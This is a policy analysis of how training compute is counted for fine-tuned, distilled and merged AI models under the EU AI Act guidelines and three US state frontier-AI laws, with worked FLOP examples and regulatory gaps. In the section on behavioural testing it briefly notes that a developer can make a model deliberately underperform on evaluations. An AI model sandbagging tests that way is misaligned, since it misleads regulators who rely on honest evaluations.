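Under the draft guidelines the Commission consulted on in April 2025, a provider could create a new model by modifying its own. According to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*, this would happen if the provider used more than a third of the original model's compute or carried out another large pre-training run. The final version treats all such work as part of the same lifecycle and applies the one-third criterion only to other companies, so a provider cannot restart the compute count by modifying its own model.

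The final guidelines also call the criterion an indication, while the draft called it a presumption. The draft seems to have relied more on fixed amounts, though law firms read it differently. Mason Hayes & Curran give its limit as roughly 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, a third of the 10²² that the draft proposed as the threshold for a general-purpose model. For systemic risk, Pinsent Masons give a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, and report that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these rules, knew of no existing modification that large. Orrick instead describes the draft limit as a third of the original model's compute.

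### A chain of modifications below a third

Suppose eight companies train a model one after another, each adding just under a third of a baseline amount of compute. If the baseline is all the compute used to train the model so far, the total grows by a factor of almost 4/3 each time. If the baseline is the compute used to train the first model, every company can add the same amount.

| Number of modifications | Total if each is measured against the model received | Total if each is measured against the first model |
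|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 × C₀ | 1.33 × C₀ |
| 2 | 1.78 × C₀ | 1.67 × C₀ |
| 4 | 3.16 × C₀ | 2.33 × C₀ |
| 8 | 9.99 × C₀ | 3.67 × C₀ |

For a first model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, total compute passes the EU threshold with the sixth modification if it compounds, and with the thirteenth if it grows linearly. No company exceeds its own limit in either case.

The Commission refers to "the original model" without defining the term, and there are reasonable arguments for both readings. One argument for reading it as the model received is that the annex on counting compute requires anyone who starts from existing weights to include the compute that produced them. Each company in the chain would then start from a model with a larger compute total than the previous company did. Another is that a company usually knows more about the model it downloads than about that model's distant ancestors.

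The wording somewhat better supports treating the first model as the original. The guidelines describe a downstream modifier as someone distinct from "the original provider", and a company that stays below a third does not become a provider. After seven such companies, the first developer is still the only provider in the chain, so its model is the natural one to call original. Oddly, under the compounding reading, the eighth company could add about 2.5 times as much compute as the first developer used and still count as having made only a minor change. If one company did exceed a third and become a provider, it would be reasonable to measure later companies against its model.

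The first-model reading still only slows the growth. To stop it, a regulator would have to add up the compute used for all the modifications and compare the total with the original model's compute. That total would already exceed a third with the second company in the table. The Commission doesn't ask for this, because its criterion concerns the compute used for "the modification", which most naturally means one company's work. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act requires.

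### When two companies cross the threshold together

Suppose a model was trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and an independent company fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10²⁴. The total, 1.1 × 10²⁵, is above the EU threshold. The Act requires the provider to notify the Commission, but it is unclear whether the modified model has a provider.

The original developer counts only 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because another company's work is not part of its model's lifecycle. The second company added 22% to that, less than a third, so the criterion does not make it a provider. But under the Commission's rule on inherited weights, the modified model's cumulative compute is 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Act presumes that such a model has high-impact capabilities. It therefore seems that a model can be presumed to pose systemic risk while nobody has a clear duty to report it.

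A single modification can fall into this gap only if the original model used more than 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because adding a third to a smaller amount does not reach 10²⁵ FLOP. In this example, the gap covers additions of between 1 × 10²⁴ and 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A company that added more would become a provider and would have to count the inherited compute and notify. A chain of modifications can reach the gap from a much smaller original model.

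For such cases, Erben and colleagues advise notifying once the original and added compute together are reasonably certain to exceed the threshold, so the two amounts should be counted together. The advice doesn't specify which company should notify. The second company is the obvious choice, since the first may not know that any further training is planned. But Erben and colleagues discuss "cross-provider" training, so they assume that the second company is a provider. The April draft had a similar limitation. According to Mondaq's *Clarifying obligations under the AI Act*, the draft could extend systemic-risk duties to a modifier whose model met the compute threshold, but only under a presumption that applied if the modifier exceeded a third.

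The Commission could close the gap by treating the crossing of 10²⁵ as a significant change in systemic risk. This would make the second company the provider, and it would be consistent with the guidelines because the one-third figure is only indicative. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, but it would have to find out about the model first. Until the Commission clarifies the point, the second company is safer notifying it.

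If the second company doesn't know the original model's compute, its limit drops to 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. Its own training used 60 times that much, so it does become a provider. It must then work out whether the total has passed 10²⁵ FLOP without knowing the original model's compute, which makes up most of that total.

### Small modifications with large effects

Any criterion based on compute assumes that a small amount of further training makes a small difference. DLA Piper's lawyers dispute this in their post on Technology's Legal Edge. They say they have seen institutions quickly change what openly available models could do by fine-tuning them on fairly small data sets, with far less than a third of the original compute, but they give no names or measurements.

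Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion parameters on high-quality artificial data, using about 2% as much compute as its original training. Its score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 45% to 68%. Previously, only models with around 34 billion parameters had done well on that test. However, the gain was confined to one kind of task, and small models seem to lack the flexible reasoning of larger ones.

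DeepSeek's R1 is a more worrying case because the improvement was broader. The later training that taught it to reason at length took about 20% of its total compute, or roughly a quarter as much as all the training before it. If another company had done this later training, its reported compute would have been below the one-third threshold. The true figure could still have been above it, because the Commission allows an error of 30% in each estimate. With errors of up to that size in both figures, a reported 25% could be anything from 13% to 46%.

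The one-third limit is not legally a safe harbour, because the test is whether the model has changed significantly, and the Commission says that each case needs its own assessment. But a modifier who wants to avoid becoming a provider will point to the number, and the objection is strong against using it that way. A much lower limit would turn large numbers of companies with routine fine-tuned models into providers, and the limit would have to fall to less than a sixteenth of its present level for a 2% modification to count.

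Erben and colleagues consider what would happen if developers stopped training larger base models and instead improved old ones using little compute. Compute thresholds would then no longer give early warning, because capabilities could advance with almost no change in total training compute. They saw no sign of this when they wrote. Composer 2 does not fit the pattern either, because Cursor kept the old base model but used far more compute on it.

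### Judging a modified model by its behaviour

A regulator could instead test how much the model has changed. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, work out how to do this in a companion to the compute study by Erben and colleagues. An evaluator first tests both models in four broad cognitive domains and gives each model a profile of four capability levels. The distance between the profiles is

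d = |o₁ − m₁| + |o₂ − m₂| + |o₃ − m₃| + |o₄ − m₄|

where oᵢ and mᵢ are the levels of the original and the modified model in domain i. If d exceeds a set limit, the modified model counts as new.

Pacchiardi and colleagues chose this distance because successive changes add up, as long as they don't move the same capability in opposite directions. Suppose one company raises two of the levels by 0.2 each, and the next company does the same again. Each step has a distance of 0.4, and the distance from the first model to the last is 0.8. With a limit of 0.5, the last model would count as new if compared with the first model, but neither company's model would if compared with the one immediately before it. An evaluator who has the first and last models can measure the whole change directly, without records from the companies in between.

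They also consider comparing the two models' answers question by question. The evaluator measures how often the models agree and corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A value of 1 means that the models always give the same answers with full confidence, and 0 means that they agree no more than two independent models of the same accuracy would. This measure can detect changes in a narrow field if the evaluator chooses suitable questions. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the capability profile because breadth is what makes a model general-purpose. But a broad profile could miss small but important modifications. A model that became much better at a few dangerous tasks might have almost the same profile as before.

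Testing also can't entirely replace measuring compute, because evaluators can test a modified model only after someone has trained it. Erben and colleagues point out that a developer can make a model underperform on tests, and that the tested version may differ from the one on sale. Pacchiardi and colleagues don't propose a numerical limit for either measure. They regard setting one as a policy decision that depends partly on how many models each limit would capture.

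They accept that testing every modified model would be a burden, and suggest finding indicators that are easier to measure, such as the compute, money or data that went into the modification. To test an indicator, researchers would apply one kind of modification at different strengths to several models, measure how far the profiles moved, and check whether the indicator predicted the change. The results would probably differ between methods, because some kinds of fine-tuning train only a small set of added weights and so use much less compute, and removing a skill from a model is far easier than adding one. The Commission's one-third criterion is an indicator of this kind, but the Commission bases it on an expectation about the modification's effects and cites no experiments that test it.

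## Distillation, synthetic data and merged models

When a company fine-tunes a model, somebody could in principle look up the compute used to train the original. Developers can also build on older models in ways that are harder to trace, by training a new model on an older one's outputs or combining the weights of several models into one. Much of the computation behind the new model then took place in other models' training runs, and its total can vary by a factor of more than 40 depending on which runs are included.

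### How one model's computation reaches another

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. In ordinary pre-training, it learns from the token that actually comes next in the text, and training lowers the loss

L = −log p(actual token)

where p is the probability that the model gave to that token. In the strict form of distillation, the student learns from all the probabilities that the teacher gave:

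L = −Σₐ p_teacher(a) × log p_student(a)

The sum runs over every possible next token a. The student gets more information this way, because the teacher's probabilities also show which other tokens would have been nearly as good. A model calculates its probabilities from raw scores called logits.

A developer without access to the teacher's logits can train the student on text the teacher writes, just as it would on text written by people. Training material that a model produces is called synthetic data. Training can also use a model's judgements. In reinforcement learning, a separate "reward model" often scores the attempts of the model being trained.

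Reusing model weights is more direct. A developer can start training from existing weights, average the weights of several models, or combine several models into one mixture-of-experts model.

Generating a token with a teacher model takes about two operations per parameter, while training a student on that token takes about six. But teachers are usually much larger than their students. A teacher with 200 billion parameters needs 4 × 10¹¹ operations to generate a token, and a student with 20 billion parameters needs 1.2 × 10¹¹ to train on it, so generating the data takes more than three times as much compute as training on it.

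### What the EU annex counts

A recital of the AI Act includes synthetic data generation in cumulative compute. In the annex to its guidelines, the European Commission generalizes this, saying that providers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This rule applies only to the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, which is used to assess whether a model has systemic risk. For the lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, providers count only the compute that directly contributes to updating the weights.

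| Computation | Counts towards 10²⁵? | Commission's reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the model's own weights | Yes | Always |
| Generating private synthetic data | Yes | Includes samples the developer discarded |
| Training weights that the developer merged, averaged or started from | Yes | They are part of the new model |
| Generating public synthetic data | No | Nobody may be able to tell it from other public data |
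| Training a teacher | No | None given |
| Training a reward model or similar helper | No | None given |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | No | They only diagnose |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No | Only people learned from them |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No | None given |

In the Commission's example of the rule on discarded samples, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The compute used to generate all 100 counts, because the developer needed them to find the 10. The Commission also says that the list of exclusions may change as technology develops.

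The exclusion for teachers covers the compute used to train them, but not the compute used to run them, so under the general rule a provider should count the forward passes that produce logits for a student. The exclusion applies even if the teacher is an earlier state of the same model. But if the student also starts from the teacher's weights, the rule on inherited weights adds the teacher's training compute to the student's total. Two students with the same teacher and similar abilities can therefore have very different totals, depending on whether the developer copied the teacher's weights or trained the student from scratch.

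Chip records are harder to use when the compute count leaves out repeated calculations, because the records include them. Even perfect records would have to be corrected, and only the developer can supply the correction.

Safety training counts if it updates the weights. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) would exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, so that developers have no reason to skimp on it. Erben and colleagues advise against such an exemption because safety training often also makes a model more capable, and the two effects are hard to separate.

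### One student and three totals

Suppose a developer trains a student model with 20 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. This takes 6 × (2 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The teacher, the 200-billion-parameter model from the three-stage example, generated 5 trillion of those tokens, which took 2 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹²) = 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training the teacher had taken 1.08 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

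| What the count includes | Total (FLOP) | Thresholds passed |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training only, as for public data | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | Neither 10²⁵ nor 10²⁶ |
| Generation as well, as for private data | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | Neither 10²⁵ nor 10²⁶ |
| Generation and the teacher's training | About 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Both |

The student is the same model in all three rows. Under the Commission's rules, its compute total is the figure in one of the first two rows, so the student stays well below the EU threshold, although its teacher is more than ten times above that threshold.

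The second row assumes that the developer kept all the text the teacher generated. If the developer filtered it heavily, generating the discarded text could take more compute than everything else combined. Generating 19 trillion tokens takes 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which brings the student's total to 10²⁵. A developer who kept fewer than about one token in four would therefore have to notify the Commission.

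Logits can have the same effect. If the teacher supplied them for all 20 trillion tokens, running it would take 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and bring the student's total to 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the threshold.

### The JRC experts' test

Erben and colleagues, the outside experts who advised the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), wanted a rule that would still work for training methods nobody has invented yet. They suggest asking two questions about any computation:

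1. Does it directly update the final model's weights?
2. Does it create inputs for training that depend on the model's current state?

If the answer to either is yes, it counts.

Their clearest illustration of the second question is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to search possible continuations before each move, and about 10¹¹ to train on that move. Counting weight updates alone would have missed more than 99% of the compute. The search counts under the test because the games reflected the system's ability at the time and would have been much less useful for training a different system. The same reasoning applies to reinforcement learning in language models, where the model being trained generates its own attempts.

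The test is also fairly clear for preference training, in which a model learns to favour better answers over worse ones. For one version of Tülu, a 405-billion-parameter model, a pool of other models wrote answers and another model graded them. Anyone could reuse those answers and grades, so the compute used to produce them does not count. The developer also had to calculate how likely a copy of its own model was to give each answer. This compute does count, because the results are useless for any other model. That calculation and the training itself together took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train the original model.

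Erben and colleagues would let a provider leave minor techniques out of its detailed accounts if together they used less than 20% of the total training compute, though the regulator could still ask about any of them. They chose 20% because the estimates from their two methods each differ by about that much from the geometric mean of the two, so anything smaller falls within the measurement error.

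The 20% rule is a sensible way to save paperwork, but 20% is a lot near a threshold. If a provider leaves out just under a fifth of its compute, a reported total of 10²⁵ FLOP could mean an actual total of almost 1.25 × 10²⁵. Omissions also always lower the total, whereas measurement errors can go either way. Generating the student's 5 trillion tokens would make up 45% of the combined total, too much to count as minor, but generating 1 trillion would make up only 14%. The Commission did not adopt the 20% rule, though it tolerates estimation errors of up to 30%. In its April 2025 draft, it had presumed approximations valid only if they changed the result by less than 5%.

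The test is less clear about teacher models. Erben and colleagues would count the compute used to run a teacher that supplies logits, but not the compute used to generate reusable text. However, a developer can also store logits and use them for several students. If the teacher scored a fixed body of text, its logits do not depend on the student's current state, so the second question would seem to exclude them. The same forward pass can produce both the logits and the text, so it is hard to justify counting one and not the other.

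### Where the experts and the Commission disagree

For the student above, Erben and colleagues would report 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP whether the synthetic data was public or private. They compare synthetic data to text written by people, which also has value outside any particular training run and can be used for many models. They think a company that generates its own data should not report a higher total than one that buys the same data. They add that developers filter synthetic data to very different degrees, so nobody can assign a fixed amount of compute to a sample. They concede that the AI Act's recital supports counting the compute used to generate synthetic data.

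An industry submission to the consultation, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, raised a more practical objection. Usually only part of a synthetic data set ends up in the final training mix, and according to the submission, isolating the compute used to generate that part is technically infeasible. The Commission's final rule largely avoids this problem because it also counts the compute used for discarded samples. A developer therefore needs only the total for its generation runs, which it should know from its job records.

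The Commission excludes compute spent on failed experiments in generating synthetic data. A developer who abandons a whole data set and starts again therefore counts only the second attempt, while one who discards 90 of every 100 samples counts the compute for all 100. The guidelines do not define the line between filtering and a failed experiment. They also give no method for counting the compute used to generate data bought from a company that keeps its model's size secret. Casper and colleagues suggest estimating that compute from the price.

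The distinction between public and private data is practical, because a developer that collects text from the internet can't know which of it came from a model. But whether data is public doesn't affect how much a student model learns from it, and a developer could lower its own compute count by publishing its synthetic data. Casper and colleagues discuss the same weakness in their own proposal, which exempts openly available resources. They suggest that regulators still count anything the developer released shortly before the project began, for example within six months, but the Commission's annex has no such exception.

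### Merged weights and mixtures of experts

When a developer averages several models that share an ancestor, simply adding their totals counts the ancestor several times. Erben and colleagues would count it once and add what is unique to each model:

C = C_base + a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ

Here aᵢ is the compute that went into model i after it split off from the base. If a developer only averages checkpoints from one run, the formula correctly gives the compute of that run.

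When models are combined into a mixture of experts, or their weights are otherwise used as a starting point, Erben and colleagues recommend counting the training compute of the largest component instead of the sum. They argue that the resulting model mostly draws on abilities its parts already have, so combining ten models of 10²⁵ FLOP does not produce the abilities of a 10²⁶ FLOP model.

The choice matters if someone combines the models of the ten companies in the previous section, each of which added 10²⁴ FLOP to the same checkpoint of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

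| Method | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Largest component only | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| Shared base once, plus each company's own training | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Full totals of all ten models | 6 × 10²⁵ |

Under the JRC experts' advice, the combined model exceeds the EU threshold if the developer averages the ten models' weights, but stays below it if the developer keeps them as separate expert networks. If the components are of equal size and share no base model, counting only the largest understates the computation by a factor equal to the number of components.

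Erben and colleagues admit that a developer could use this rule to hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. They still recommend the rule because it is practical and they had seen no evidence that anyone did this or that it would be an efficient way to train. If such evidence appeared, they would have regulators reconsider whether to add up the compute of all the components. They already count both totals when a developer trains a language model and an image model separately and then joins them.

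The Commission did not follow them on the largest component. Its annex counts the compute used to train all the weights that went into the new model, though it does not say that a shared base counts only once. Counting all of it better suits a threshold on cumulative compute. The sum may well overstate what a merged model can do, but the provider can then contest the classification, whereas nobody would challenge a total that is too low.

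A separate question is which parameters to count while a mixture-of-experts model is being trained. Erben and colleagues count only the parameters in use. Counting all of them would raise the compute total for Kimi K2.5 more than 30-fold. In the Commission's final formula, P is the total number of parameters, but the formula is meant for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. The annex's more general method multiplies the number of passes by the operations in each pass, so only the parameters in use count.

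Merging takes hardly any computation, so the company that does it will fall far below the one-third criterion for becoming a provider. The merged model may then exceed 10²⁵ FLOP without anyone having a clear duty to report it. The April 2025 draft, the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), would have prevented this. It made a modifier the provider of a systemic-risk model if the original was below the threshold and the combined total was above it, however little compute the modifier had added. This applied only if the modifier knew the original's compute or could reasonably be expected to know it. The Mondaq summary cited earlier tied this rule to the one-third limit, but the draft made it a separate condition.

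The industry submission asked the Commission to remove this condition. It argued that a small company could become responsible for a systemic-risk model after a trivial change, and that developers might avoid minor safety improvements to stay under the limit. Those objections are fair, but the final guidelines removed the condition without replacing it.

### How much capability distillation transfers

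DistilBERT, a small language model distilled from BERT in 2019, kept 97% of BERT's measured performance using 3% of the compute that had gone into training the larger model. But its developers also started it from part of BERT's weights, so under the Commission's rule on inherited weights, BERT's training compute would count toward DistilBERT's total.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, ran a much more systematic comparison at Apple. They trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens, and measured how well each model predicted new text. They write the compute cost of a student as

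C ≈ 3F(S) × D_S + F(T) × (a × D_S + b × 3D_T)

F(S) and F(T) are the numbers of operations per token in a forward pass of the student and the teacher. D_S and D_T are the numbers of tokens they trained on. The factors a and b, each between 0 and 1, are the fractions of the compute for running and training the teacher, respectively, that are counted. The Commission's treatment of logits corresponds to a = 1 and b = 0.

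With b = 0, distillation can beat ordinary training, but only up to a certain amount of compute, which rises with the size of the student. Beyond that point, ordinary training does at least as well. When Busbridge and colleagues counted the teacher's training and produced just one student, distillation always gave a worse model than ordinary training with the same total compute. Its advantage comes from using a teacher that has already been trained, and the Commission leaves out the teacher's training.

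Adding all of the teacher's training compute to the student's total would instead overstate what the student received. In these experiments, the teacher's effect on the student depended only on how well the teacher predicted text. Past a certain point, improving the teacher made the student worse, because the student could no longer imitate it well. A teacher's compute is therefore a poor measure of what its student received.

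Distillation looks less favorable in fine-tuning experiments. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (Lambert and Luccioni, 2026) measured the energy used to fine-tune three student models on a single H100, with and without a 32-billion-parameter teacher. It measured quality as the average share of the teacher's scores that a student reached on five benchmarks.

| Student's parameters | Existing training data | Text written by the teacher |
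|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 7.0 kWh, quality 0.69 | 16.7 kWh, quality 0.71 |
| 7 billion | 19.5 kWh, quality 0.90 | 28.3 kWh, quality 0.79 |
| 13 billion | 34.6 kWh, quality 0.99 | 40.7 kWh, quality 0.85 |

The energy figures for distillation include running the teacher but not training it. For the smallest student, distillation used about 2.4 times as much energy and improved results very slightly. For the two larger students, it used more energy and gave worse results. Training on the teacher's logits had similar outcomes. Lambert and Luccioni conclude that distillation can still be worthwhile if several students share the teacher's outputs, since the developer then generates them only once.

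The students without a teacher were also partly distilled from another model, because one of the existing data sets, OpenR1-Math-220k, consists of solutions that DeepSeek's R1 wrote. Neither column includes the computation behind R1.

These were also small models, and the two studies measured different things. Together they suggest that the benefit ranges from large to negative, depending on the teacher, the student and the data. Nobody has found a stable ratio that a regulator could use to decide how many of a teacher's operations to add to a student's total.

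### Epoch AI's criticism

In a 2025 article written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, Epoch AI argues that the usual sum of pre-training and later training compute covers a shrinking part of what makes models capable. Teacher models, synthetic data and reward models can all take a lot of compute, and most rules ignore some or all of it. Google DeepMind has an interest in how compute is counted because its models are subject to these rules.

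Generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 with the stronger GPT-4o took about 25% as much compute as pre-training phi-4, although Epoch AI calls this a relatively extreme case. Meta distilled the smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth. Moonshot used models to build practice environments for Kimi K2, with tools, tasks and marking schemes. These environments shape what a model learns, but they are not clearly synthetic data.

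Epoch AI acknowledges that the EU counts synthetic data, so its criticism applies more strongly to rules like the revoked American executive order. It also notes that its own published compute estimates leave out the same items, so anyone using them to check which models have passed a threshold will miss some that pass only under the EU's broader definition.

Counting compute from more activities would not answer all of the criticism, because a plain sum treats every operation as equal, while an operation in one kind of training can improve a model far more than an operation in another. According to Epoch AI's best guess, OpenAI made its o1 model from GPT-4o with less than 10% extra compute. The score on a set of graduate-level science questions rose from 48% to 77%, though part of the gain came from letting the model think for longer when answering. Spending the same extra compute on more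 pre-training would have made almost no difference.

Epoch AI does not propose a corrected formula, because researchers don't yet know how the different kinds of training interact. It recommends research into better measures, direct tests of what models can do, and rules for companies or uses instead of single models. It still considers compute useful for picking out which models deserve a closer look. An incomplete count can do this as long as the omissions are similar for all models. Distillation is a problem because a student model can get most of its abilities from computation that its own count leaves out.

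### Reasons to leave teachers out

The main reason not to count a teacher's whole training compute towards every student is that developers reuse teachers. A large model may serve millions of customers and help to train dozens of students, and its developer would have built it without any of those students. If all its compute counted each time, a university that fine-tuned a small model on a few thousand of the example teacher's answers would have a model above the American threshold.

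Dividing the teacher's compute among its uses works poorly, though it seems fairer, because nobody knows the teacher's lifetime output when the student is finished. Suppose the teacher generates 500 trillion tokens over its lifetime, 5 trillion of them for the student. The student's share would be 1% of the teacher's 1.08 × 10²⁶ FLOP, bringing the student's total to about 5.5 × 10²⁴. If the teacher ends up generating 1,000 trillion tokens instead, that total falls to 4.9 × 10²⁴, although the student has not changed. Erben and colleagues add that there is no reliable way to trace a student's improvement to a particular amount of a teacher's compute.

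Double counting is a weaker objection. A threshold applies to each model separately, so the totals for several students can each include the same teacher's compute without error. An error arises only if one model's total includes the same training run twice, for instance because the teacher and student share a base model. Counting each run once would solve this, as it does for merged models, but it requires a full record of the lineage.

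Such records often do not exist. UltraFeedback, a public data set for preference training, contains answers from 17 models, many of them closed models whose developers have not disclosed their training compute. Text from the internet also includes an unknown amount of model output. A developer that had to count the compute of every teacher model could not calculate its total, even if it tried to comply.

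These arguments are convincing when the teacher model belongs to someone else, but much less so when one company trains both models, because it knows both figures and that the first model helped produce the second. Casper and colleagues call the omission of such teachers the "distillation loophole". They cite DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted budget of $6 million left out the cost of training R1, which DeepSeek had used to help train V3.

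Casper and colleagues would have developers count all the compute used for a project, including compute for teachers they train and services they buy, but not the compute behind models that others have made freely available. The student's total in the example would then be 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP if its developer had also trained the teacher, and 4.4 × 10²⁴ if the teacher was another company's open model. Companies in a formal partnership would count as one developer. Casper and colleagues also want a separate threshold for cost, because a bill for using a closed model is easy to audit even when the compute behind it is unknown. They say the Commission's draft supported counting teachers, which would make the final guidelines a step back.

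The omission does less harm if the teacher is on the market, since a model trained with 1.08 × 10²⁶ FLOP already has systemic-risk duties. But a developer may keep a large teacher in-house and release only its students, and it is uncertain whether the AI Act covers such a teacher. A recital exempts a model that its provider uses only in-house, as long as no product or service for others depends on that use and people's rights are not affected. According to the same recital, however, models with systemic risk should always keep their duties. The Commission could also argue that the students depend on their teacher, but it could not learn from the students' compute totals that the teacher exists.

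## Rules for attributing compute to a model lineage

A graph can show fine-tuning, merging and distillation in one picture. Each point is a model, or a checkpoint that somebody trained further. An arrow runs from an older model to a newer one if the newer model started from the older one's weights or learned from its outputs. In the three-stage example, weight arrows run from the developer's first checkpoint to its second, and from there to the second company's model. An output arrow then leads to the distilled student. (When a model learns from its own attempts in reinforcement learning, that work stays inside a single point.)

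An attribution rule decides which points in the graph count towards a given model.

### Four rules

Let a(v) be the compute that somebody spent on making model v from its parents, including any compute used to generate its training text. The main rules are then:

| Rule | Total for model v |
|---|---|
| Own computation only | C(v) = a(v) |
| Sum along inherited weights | C(v) = Σ a(u), for all u in W(v) |
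| Largest ancestor | C(v) = a(v) + max C(p), for all p in P(v) |
| Whole causal history | C(v) = Σ a(u), for all u in H(v) |

P(v) contains the models whose weights v inherited directly. W(v) contains v and every model reached by following weight arrows backwards from v. H(v) is defined the same way, but using both weight and output arrows.

Both sums include each ancestor once, however many paths lead to it. Suppose a developer copies the checkpoint that took 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and trains the copy on answers from the finished model, which took 1.08 × 10²⁶ in total. Adding the two parents' totals gives 2.04 × 10²⁶, which counts the checkpoint's 9.6 × 10²⁵ twice. The whole causal history is 1.08 × 10²⁶ plus the compute used in the new training.

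The next table applies the rules to the running example. The last row is the model from the previous section that keeps ten companies' models as separate experts. All ten descend from one checkpoint.

| Model | Own only | Inherited weights | Largest ancestor | Whole history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's first checkpoint | 7.2 × 10²⁵ | 7.2 × 10²⁵ | 7.2 × 10²⁵ | 7.2 × 10²⁵ |
| After further training | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 9.6 × 10²⁵ | 9.6 × 10²⁵ | 9.6 × 10²⁵ |
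| Second company's model | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.08 × 10²⁶ | 1.08 × 10²⁶ | 1.08 × 10²⁶ |
| Distilled student | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.12 × 10²⁶ |
| Ten experts combined | Almost 0 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |

If only a model's own computation counts, no model in the table reaches 10²⁶ FLOP. The second company's model exceeds that threshold if compute is summed along inherited weights, but the student exceeds it only if the whole causal history counts. The largest-ancestor rule gives the same result as the weight sum unless developers merge models.

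The weight sum seems the best of the four rules for a threshold meant to pick out capable models, because a model starts with all the abilities of the weights it inherits, while the benefit of distillation varies widely. The rule's main gap is that it omits the compute used to train an in-house teacher when the developer releases only the student.

### What the three state laws count

Dunne's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) says that the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois look deliberately coordinated. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

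Their definitions of a frontier model are nearly identical. Each counts the compute used for the original run and for later modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", in the wording of the California law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). This rule is straightforward to apply when the same developer trains and modifies the model.

The rule is less clear when a second developer takes over. The original run seems to count regardless of who carried it out, but later work counts only if "the developer" did it. If that means the developer of the model in question, the second company in the example counts the first run and its own reinforcement learning, for a total of 8.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The 2.4 × 10²⁵ in between is excluded because another company used it. If it means any developer in the chain, the total is 1.08 × 10²⁶ and the model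 is a frontier model.

Even then, it is doubtful that anyone would have duties under California's law. The law applies to a "frontier developer", which must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. The first developer used 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the second company 1.2 × 10²⁵, so neither qualifies. California in effect includes the compute used to train inherited weights when classifying a model, but counts only a company's own compute when deciding who is responsible. This prevents a developer from avoiding the law by splitting its own training into stages, but does not cover a chain of independent companies.

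The amending bill from the New York State Senate (2026) repeats both definitions. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a developer more briefly, as a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" for such a model. Those specifications include the original run, so a regulator could argue that inherited compute counts and the second company is therefore covered. The company would reply that it did not use that computing power itself. Both readings are reasonable, and Illinois lawmakers may only have wanted to shorten California's sentence.

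New York and Illinois, unlike California, define a "person" to include a group of persons "acting in concert". If the developer and the second company planned the three stages together, their compute could be added up, and they would pass the threshold as a group. California's act counts affiliates, meaning companies under common control, only when adding up revenue to decide which developers are large. Two subsidiaries could therefore each use 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the same model without either clearly being a frontier developer under that act, although their parent company might count as having "initiated" the training.

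| Question | California | New York as signed in 2025 | New York as amended | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the original run count towards a modified model? | Yes | No explicit rule | Yes | Yes |
| Do other companies' later modifications count? | Unclear | No explicit rule | Unclear | Unclear |
| Does distillation alone bring a model under the law? | No | Yes, above $5 million | No | No |
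| What must a company have used or spent itself? | 10²⁶ operations | $100 million | 10²⁶ operations | Unclear |
| Do companies acting in concert count as one? | Not stated | Yes | Yes | Yes |

By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify this. These aims conflict in a lineage. A company can easily predict its own compute, but a rule based on that figure alone misses models with several developers. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, lists which companies to cover among the choices California still has to make.

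A federal law might not close the gap either. The draft Great American AI Act in the House uses the same definition of a frontier model as the three states, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026).

### New York's abandoned distillation clause

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) originally classified a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if its compute cost more than $5 million. The clause applied to any supervised training that used a larger model, or its output, to help train a smaller model with similar capabilities. New York removed the clause in March 2026, before the law took effect, and adopted California's language instead.

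The clause avoided the difficult calculation of how much of the teacher's compute to add to the student's total. The legal test was only whether the teacher was a frontier model and whether the student was expensive enough to matter. This handled teachers better than any of the four sums did.

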